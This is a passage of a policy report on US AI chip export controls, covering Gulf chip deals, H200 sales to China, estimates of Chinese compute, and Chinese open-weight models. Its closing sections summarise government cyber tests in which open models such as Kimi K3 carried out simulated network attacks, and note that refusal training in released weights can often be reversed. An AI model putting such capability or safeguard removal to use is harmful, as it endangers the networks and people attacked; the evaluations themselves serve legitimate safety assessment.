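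BIS did not approve the first large shipments under the deal until October 2025, and these were for American companies' projects and excluded G42. In November it authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for itself, subject to security and reporting requirements. Even if each chip had only the TPP of the older B200 (about 36,000), the total would be 1.26 billion TPP, more than one and a half times the UAE's old quota.

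### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia launched its own AI company, Humain, on the eve of Trump's visit. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company, which belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia announced that Humain would buy several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The purchases still required a licence. BIS authorised them in November 2025, at the same time as G42's and with the same limit of 35,000 chips.

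Humain owns its data centres and plans to run many of the chips itself. It has agreed to develop a site of around 500 megawatts with xAI and to host equipment for Amazon. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said Humain would not buy from Huawei. A Saudi draft law of April 2025 would let some data centres operate as "data embassies", where a foreign country's law governs the data inside. That could reassure foreign governments about their citizens' records, but would not by itself require anyone to test a frontier model.

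| Arrangement | Who owns the site | Who runs the chips | Whose law applies | Main assurances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft and local data-centre companies, including one in the G42 group | Microsoft | US law for the chips and the operator; UAE law for the site | Agreement with G42, with penalties through arbitration in London |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | As above | UAE alignment with US security rules; matching investment |
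| G42's own chips | G42 | G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | US export law for the chips; UAE law for the rest | Security and reporting conditions |
| Humain's own chips | Humain | Humain | US export law for the chips; Saudi law for the rest | Security and reporting conditions; no Huawei equipment |

### July 2026: approval by name

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members get the most generous exceptions from export licences. The UAE was the first Arab country to get this status (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS listed among its reasons the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. BIS also credited the UAE with a working system of export controls and said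 that a BIS officer was based there to monitor trade.

Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the UAE's licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement and exempted certain recipients by name:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

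The final recipient of the chips and all end users must be on the list. Anthropic is not, although it rents much of its compute from companies that are. BIS also plans to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explained that the change widened the UAE's access to licence exceptions but did not abolish the licence requirements, contrary to some press reports suggesting that the country could now buy controlled technology freely. Private Emirati companies could use some exceptions at once, such as the one for temporary exports, but BIS had to approve each company by name before it could receive AI chips without a licence. BIS expected the change to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but that number understates the effect on AI chips, because a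 single application can cover tens of thousands of them.

The rule treats G42 oddly. G42 and Core42 must apply to stay on the list if they don't become "U.S. companies" by the April deadline, but the rule doesn't define what would make G42 American. G42 could easily move its headquarters, but Sheikh Tahnoon would still be the UAE's national security adviser.

New applicants must convince the commerce secretary, who has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the approval process "undefined". BIS will consider a company's record and ability to comply, but the published rule has no equivalent of the guards, yearly audits and customer reports in the 2025 scheme. It also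 sets no limit on the number of chips or the size of the models that recipients may train. Private agreements with G42 or the UAE government may contain such terms, but outsiders cannot check.

Saudi Arabia's status did not change, so Humain still needed licences. The November 2026 rule introduced a presumption of approval for UAE buyers outside the list, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Even the listed companies still faced controls on particular uses and users, including the rule's new limits on Chinese tenants.

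### Gulf money in American developers

Gulf investors own stakes in the AI companies that want to use Gulf data centres. G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, founded MGX in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it as well. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it was one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture in the United States. Qatar's sovereign fund has bought shares in Anthropic and xAI. In February 2026, Humain announced a $3 billion investment in xAI.

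These are minority stakes, and no Gulf investor is publicly known to have a seat on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies that can recommend blocking a deal on security grounds, mostly reviews deals that give investors control, board rights or access to sensitive technology, so a passive stake can fall outside its authority.

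An investor can have influence without any of those rights if a company expects to need its money again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this problem in a message to staff that WIRED published in July 2025. He thought a purely financial stake would give Gulf states little direct leverage, but the prospect of investment in later rounds could give them soft power. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024. Amodei now argued that it was hard to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital, and that the company should take the money and refuse any conditions. There is no public evidence that a Gulf shareholder has changed a developer's decision about safety or access. But OpenAI has more to lose than most developers from a quarrel with Abu Dhabi, because companies with the same chairman supply it with both capital and a site.

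The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that, days before the 2025 inauguration, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denied that the president had a conflict of interest. The Journal's report doesn't prove that the purchase affected any chip licence, but it gives critics a reason to want the terms of the deals made public.

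### Do the deals extend American rules?

Supporters say the deals bind the Gulf to the American system. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* describes the UAE as a "trusted node" in the US technology supply chain. G42 gave up Huawei equipment and Chinese investments to get American chips. To stay near the frontier, it will need more chips, software and repairs, all of which Washington can withhold. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also dismissed fears of smuggling from the new sites. He said the server racks weigh about two tons, so an inspector could visit a data centre and count them.

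Counting racks would reveal a large theft of chips, but not who was using the chips over a network or whether someone had copied a model's weights. American operators make both of these problems easier to manage, which is a good reason to distinguish Stargate UAE's chips from those that G42 and Humain run themselves.

Supporters also argue that the Gulf would otherwise have turned to China. As with the argument against the quotas, the weakness is China's limited supply. Huawei could not have supplied a 5-gigawatt campus in 2025 or 2026, so Washington could probably have asked for more than it got, at least in public commitments. Washington might reasonably have worried about later years, when China may have more to export.

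Critics say the deals put frontier compute where oversight is weakest. The UAE imposes no general duties on AI developers, and its armed forces can now receive advanced AI chips without an American licence. Saudi Arabia relies largely on voluntary AI principles and data law. The objection applies more strongly to Gulf developers than to American ones. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, California's disclosure law would still cover the company, and so would the EU's AI Act once it sold the model in Europe. But G42 could train a model of the same size for Emirati government use with almost no outside scrutiny. Under the 2025 rule, a company with national approved status would have needed permission from BIS to train a frontier model at home.

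American conditions would do little to fill that gap, because they mainly address risks from China by covering who owns the chips, who can access them and where they might go next. None of the published assurances requires G42 or Humain to test a model for dangerous capabilities or report an incident. The United States does not impose binding federal duties of this kind on its own frontier developers either. The deals may well keep chips away from the Chinese military without adding any supervision of the models that Gulf companies train on them.

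Location also affects who could attack or seize the chips. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. A cluster in Abu Dhabi is within range of Iranian weapons, and the UAE could take control of the building in a dispute with Washington. The United States could then stop further deliveries, but the chips already there might remain useful for frontier training for several years.

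## April 2025 to November 2026: selling older chips to China, and what the controls have achieved

While the Trump administration bargained with the Gulf states over Nvidia's newest chips, it was also deciding which older ones Nvidia could sell to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it allowed them again that summer. In December it agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

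### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an estimate that the new licence requirement would cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales.

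Nvidia also hoped to sell the B30A, a reduced version of its newer Blackwell chips, but President Trump ruled that out in November (Tom's Hardware, *Trump says no Blackwell chips to be sold to China*). On 8 December he offered the older H200 and AMD's MI325X instead, for a 25% fee (JD Supra). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which had made the 15% arrangement legally doubtful, so the government collects the 25% as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States for inspection on the way to China (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the new export rule (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

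BIS published that rule on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 (about 15,800 and 4,800) and the MI325X (about 20,900 and 6,000) are below both limits, while the B200 (about 36,000 and 8,000) is above both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets further conditions:

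- The exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

The volume limit rules out another China-only chip like the H800 in this performance range, because a chip with no American sales would have a quota of zero. The rule also keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Alibaba could get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but would probably be refused them for one in Malaysia.

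### Beijing holds back the buyers

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that selling Nvidia's "fourth best" product to China would keep the country dependent on American technology. Senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. Regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips and publicly questioned the chips' security. By October Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*).

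The offer of a better chip did not change this policy much. Nvidia planned to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026, but Chinese officials had yet to approve any purchases and were considering whether to make buyers also purchase a set ratio of domestic chips (Business Standard, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, 2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). In May 2026 Beijing was still blocking the H20 and H200, and it banned imports of an Nvidia gaming card that AI developers had been buying (Antena 3, *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, citing the Financial Times).

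In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. By November several large companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 were stuck in Hong Kong. These figures come from unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October. That would be only $4,000 for each chip in the Hong Kong stockpile, so either Nvidia had not counted most of them as sales that quarter or the sources overstated the number.

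Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Huang had lost his job the week before, over a relationship with a woman under US government investigation for possible links to Chinese intelligence and chip smuggling. The company reinstated him on 23 November.

That month, Trump said he might allow Blackwell sales in "two years or three years", when newer chips had replaced them. His term ends in January 2029, so he could still make that decision himself. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, want to block the sales by law. Their AI Overwatch Act had reached the final negotiations over the annual defence bill, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*.

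Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him describing a "paucity of orders" for it. But Chinese companies clearly want Nvidia hardware. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker graphics card, worth over $35 billion in total at list price. Beijing is the main reason they haven't bought more H200s.

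### Would sales make China dependent?

Huang, Sacks and Lutnick all argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers on American technology. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's equivalent takes a lot of work. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has less reason to move, and Huawei then gets less money and less help finding faults in its software. Supporters of sales predict that a ban will give Huawei a protected home market from which it will later export. Huang also points out that half of the world's AI developers are in China, according to Mint's *America's chip restrictions are biting in China*. Chinese sales, which came to just over $17 billion in Nvidia's 2025 financial year, also bring in money that the company can spend on research.

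Opponents think the sales give China the one AI input it is short of. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025) argued that China equalled or surpassed the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, but not in AI chips. He calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would let each company build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating. He predicted that Chinese models would catch up faster and that Chinese cloud companies would start to compete abroad.

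At present, H200s sold to China mostly add to the supply of Huawei chips rather than replace them. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and still couldn't make enough to meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). If Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's sales take little business from it, which weakens the case for allowing them. The argument about research money has a similar weakness, because Nvidia could barely meet American demand and so could sell most of its output outside China.

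The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, which opposes the sales, says that some supporters also claim Chinese chips are already as good as American ones. This claim is hard to reconcile with the dependence argument, since a customer with an equally good domestic chip would depend on Nvidia only for its software.

Both sides of the debate over chip sales misjudged Beijing. McGuire thought its refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get something better, but Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington offered the H200. It may still have been holding out for Blackwell. Supporters of sales assumed that China would let its companies become dependent on American chips, but officials have let in only a few Nvidia chips for training, where domestic ones are weakest, and steered inference to Huawei. DeepSeek gave Huawei,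 but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to its V4 model, released in April 2026, so that Huawei could prepare its chips. If this continues, each sale will add to Chinese compute without creating much dependence.

### How much compute China has

Outsiders can only estimate how many AI chips China has, and the Chinese government may be unable to count them either. ChinaTalk added up the chips from every known source and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. About 900,000 were Chinese-made, 460,000 were legal imports, and the rest were smuggled in or rented abroad.

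In a second article, ChinaTalk estimated how many chips China has from how much computing it uses. It estimated that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this work requires the equivalent of about 431,000 H100s. Training requires another 128,000, for a total of about 559,000. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are active at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or between jobs. Dividing 559,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million again.

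Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies legally own. At the end of 2025 these companies owned about a million H100-equivalents, just over 5% of the world total, and their share had been falling.

| Method | H100-equivalents | Range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up every source | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Smuggled and rented chips are partly guesswork |
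| Work back from use | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million | Depends heavily on the 20% assumption |
| Count legally owned chips | About 1 million | Not given | Omits smuggled and rented chips, and smaller Chinese makers |

The agreement between the two ChinaTalk figures is weak evidence for either, because the second depends heavily on the share of chips that are active. If that share were 15% instead of 20%, the second estimate would be 3.7 million. Direct observation adds little, because the database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10–20% of Chinese computing performance. The research firm Bernstein puts Chinese AI compute in 2025 at 14% of the American total, close to the seven-to-one ratio in Epoch AI's location figures.

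All these estimates are also based on the chips' rated speeds. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. Domestic chips may therefore contribute less than the totals suggest, but the totals understate the H20's value for inference.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from the Commerce Department's 200,000 AI chips to about 750,000. The higher figure is inferred from a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would ship roughly 1.5 million chips in 2026, twice as many as the year before. Some of the difference comes from counting dies instead of finished chips. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimated 600,000 to 650,000 large dies for 2025, enough for only about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use two dies each. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought Huawei might have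 1.5 million dies but only enough high-bandwidth memory for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips.

SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies, probably has enough factory capacity for now. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and thought Huawei would need at most 20,000. The Wall Street Journal gives about 30,000 for all Chinese makers of advanced chips in 2025 and a target of more than 500,000 by 2030. SMIC gets substantially fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does, according to Tom's Hardware, which gives no percentage. In 2025 the Chinese government also decided who got SMIC's output and gave Huawei priority, so Huawei grew partly by taking output that would have gone to other Chinese designers.

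Memory is a more immediate problem. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun to make HBM3 memory, which South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030. The performance of its chips would then hold Huawei back, and Epoch AI thinks it will stay three to four years behind that of Nvidia's chips.

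McGuire doubled the high-end estimates of Huawei's production, to 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still calculated that it would have only 4% of Nvidia's total processing power in the first year and 2% in the second. He also noted that the chips Huawei planned for 2026 had a lower TPP than the 910C, perhaps because TSMC had made most of the earlier dies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is more optimistic. He told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind, that capacity was the only real problem from 2026 to 2028, and that the shortage would probably ease considerably within five years.

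The Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) says the controls have helped Huawei catch up. It argues that Huawei lost access to TSMC, moved production to mainland China and was making the improved 910B there by 2022. But Huawei also got 910B dies from TSMC through Sophgo, so the chip is weak evidence of what Chinese factories could make. ITIF also cited analysts who expected the 910C to match the H100, but DeepSeek's tests did not support that forecast.

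### What Chinese developers say about shortages

In May 2025, a month after the H20 restriction, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train "a few more generations" of models. Tencent had found that it could train good models on smaller clusters and was improving its software to serve more users with the same chips (NBC Los Angeles' *Chinese tech giants reveal how they're dealing with U.S. chip curbs*).

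DeepSeek had already delayed a model that year because it lacked chips, according to people familiar with its work cited by Mint. The company also named compute as a constraint in its December technical paper.

By November 2026 Lau was also pessimistic, saying that the new US rule on renting chips abroad "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay Tencent's next models (CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai are more vulnerable, because they have no profitable business to support them and need new models to attract investors. Companies that only build applications have noticed little effect, the founder of one told AFP (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow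 over Chinese AI labs*).

Executives have reasons to slant these statements. In 2025 they wanted to reassure shareholders, and in 2026 a US rule was a convenient explanation for a late model. Prices are harder to distort, and by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. That shows a real shortage, but Washington allowed H200 sales for most of that year, so Beijing's import limits must explain part of the increase. A Blackwell server, which Washington had never allowed to be sold to China, cost over 20 million yuan.

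### Separating the controls from everything else

Economists have studied the controls' effect on American companies more than their effect on Chinese AI. A 2024 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that after the government restricted sales to particular Chinese customers, the US suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% on average, a combined loss of roughly $130 billion in market value. The suppliers' profits and employment also declined. But a CSIS study of thirty firms found no harm to innovation, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Both findings can be right, since a company can lose sales and keep up its research. Neither study measures whether Chinese developers slowed down.

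To measure that, researchers would need to know how much compute China would have had without the controls. McGuire says that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before 2022. Nvidia's chips now provide about 13 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, so at the same share China would have 2.6 to 3.3 million of them. It legally bought fewer than half a million. If ChinaTalk's middle estimates are right, smuggling and foreign rental covered between half and two-thirds of the difference. This rough calculation assumes that Chinese companies would have increased their spending as fast as American ones, which is doubtful. American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones do. McGuire attributes the gap to a lack of chips, but weaker profits could also be a reason.

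Other things blur the picture:

- Stockpiles delay the effect. Tencent's comfortable position in 2025 reflected earlier purchases.
- Developers keep finding ways to train with less compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as innovation under constraint. But competition and cost also encourage efficiency, and the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 were still strong chips.
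- A good Chinese model may owe something to banned hardware. One study claims to have found numerical traces of training on Blackwell chips in the published weights of leading Chinese models, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.
- Chinese government policy reduces the supply as well, by keeping H200s out.

There is good evidence that China has much less compute than it wants and that US and allied controls are a major cause. The evidence on how much this has slowed China's model development is weaker. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese developers remained only about six months behind their American competitors for some time. This could mean that the controls failed, or that Chinese developers would have caught up without them.

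### Findings that would settle more of it

The November 2026 rule is a better test than the earlier controls because it quickly cuts off one large source of compute. If compute matters as much as supporters of the controls believe, Chinese developers should postpone or shrink their training runs in 2027, and the gap with American models should widen. Smaller Chinese developers should also fall behind Tencent and Alibaba, which have stockpiles. The comparison within China would be especially useful because new training methods spread to all Chinese developers. The test will still be imperfect, because Nvidia stopped H200 shipments in the same week, American developers are trying to prevent distillation, and Beijing could release the chips in Hong Kong at any time.

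The controls would be failing if the gap stayed at about six months after the stockpiles ran down and the smuggling routes closed. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips (Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*). If V5 is competitive, it will show that Huawei's chips can train a frontier model, but not that Huawei can supply every other Chinese developer.

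The controls will have backfired only if they caused enough extra progress in China's own chips to outweigh the imports it lost. Rising sales at Huawei are not enough to prove this, because China was investing heavily in its own chips long before 2022, as CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) points out. Stronger signs would include Huawei meeting all domestic demand and exporting large clusters, or foreign developers choosing to write for its software. None of this had happened by November 2026. A ban on chip sales gives Huawei customers, while a ban on chipmaking tools limits how many it can serve. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow China down. If Liang is right about the next five years, they could hold Chinese developers back until about 2028 and leave Huawei a stronger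 competitor in the 2030s. Whether that is a good trade depends largely on how soon the most important AI systems arrive.

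## January 2025 to November 2026: open-weight models and distillation

US chip controls limit what Chinese developers can train, but they don't stop developers from giving away finished models. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released two open-weight models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It made R1 by training V3 further to work through problems step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, at a thirtieth of the cost. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

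### What V3's published cost left out

Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which put the cost of training at $5.6 million. That figure assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour for the 2.79 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported, which is about 57 days on its 2,048 H800s. Training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip would have performed about 330 trillion operations per second. This is a third of the chip's rated speed at 16 bits, so the reported chip-hours are plausible.

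The cost DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only the final training run and, as its report stated, excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips, which would have been about $70 million at 2022 H100 prices. American developers rarely publish the cost of a single run, so many commentators compared the cost of V3's final run with its rivals' entire budgets.

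Critics of export controls thought DeepSeek's V3 showed that good engineers could make up for weaker chips, and that the shortage had pushed them to do so. Supporters, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls every year, and that a company with more chips gains more from the same methods. They also pointed out that the H800 chips used to train V3 were legal to sell to China until October 2023, so V3 was weak evidence about the stricter controls that followed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the chip bans, not money.

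Results from later models partly support both sides. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from three months earlier, with an estimated one-eighth of the training compute. But OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 that August, with perhaps 16 times R1's compute, and DeepSeek's V3.2 had only reached 146.5 by December. More compute seems to have given American developers a short lead. The compute figures for closed models are rough, and some of DeepSeek's efficiency may have come from copying, which is a separate dispute.

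### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have each measured how long open models take to match closed ones. AISI did so in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

| Tester and date | Open-weight models | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
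| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best available | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The May 2026 average gap of four months corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual models are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the best open model in the data, scored 151.6, but Epoch AI's confidence interval runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

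CAISI estimated a longer lag for V4 Pro than DeepSeek's own results suggested, partly because it chose different tests. DeepSeek's results put the model level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks were private, so developers could not have trained on their questions. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public science test, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

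CAISI combined the results using a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the values that best fit all the results. On this scale, V4 scored close to GPT-5, which was eight months old. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4, so its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4's.

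*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It cautions that tests can overstate the gap too, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. This is less of a worry with V4 because CAISI hosted the model itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

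UK AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The institute also tested models on simulated company networks, including one where an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert some 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that network as a model from the previous November. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models for most of 2025. It warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

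### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and described it as the world's largest open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within hours, K3 led a public ranking of models that build web pages, ahead of Claude Fable 5, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026). So many people signed up that Moonshot ran short of compute and suspended new subscriptions. The company later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

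K3 looked weaker in the first government tests. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 flaws on average. On the 32-step network, K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the leading American models 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, which no open model had done in the institutes' earlier tests. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure full capability, so the results don't compare the products customers can buy.

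### American companies as customers

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. The most quoted evidence of demand comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), 60% of the tokens OpenRouter's American users requested in August 2026 came from open models, most of them Chinese.

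This share probably doesn't represent the whole market. Companies that use only OpenAI or Anthropic can buy from them directly, so OpenRouter tends to attract customers who shop around. Its data also leaves out companies that run open models on their own servers, so the share could be too high or too low.

The evidence is firmer for individual companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. These companies told congressional investigators that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The gap can be much smaller with cheap American models. CAISI found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41% more on the others.

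### What becomes of the safeguards

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious use, ban customers, or withdraw the model. It loses these other controls over copies that other people run from published weights. Those copies keep the refusal training, which is part of the weights, but UK AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it, and neither the developer nor a government can recall the old copies.

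Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. At 4 bits per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which fills the memory of ten H200 chips. Few individuals own that much hardware, but many companies, universities and governments can rent it. A state can also require commercial hosts on its territory to filter and monitor use. Smaller models are harder to supervise, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

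Like V3, several later Chinese open models fall below the compute thresholds in EU and Californian law. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP each, roughly half the EU's threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, but it can't retrieve weights that have already been released.

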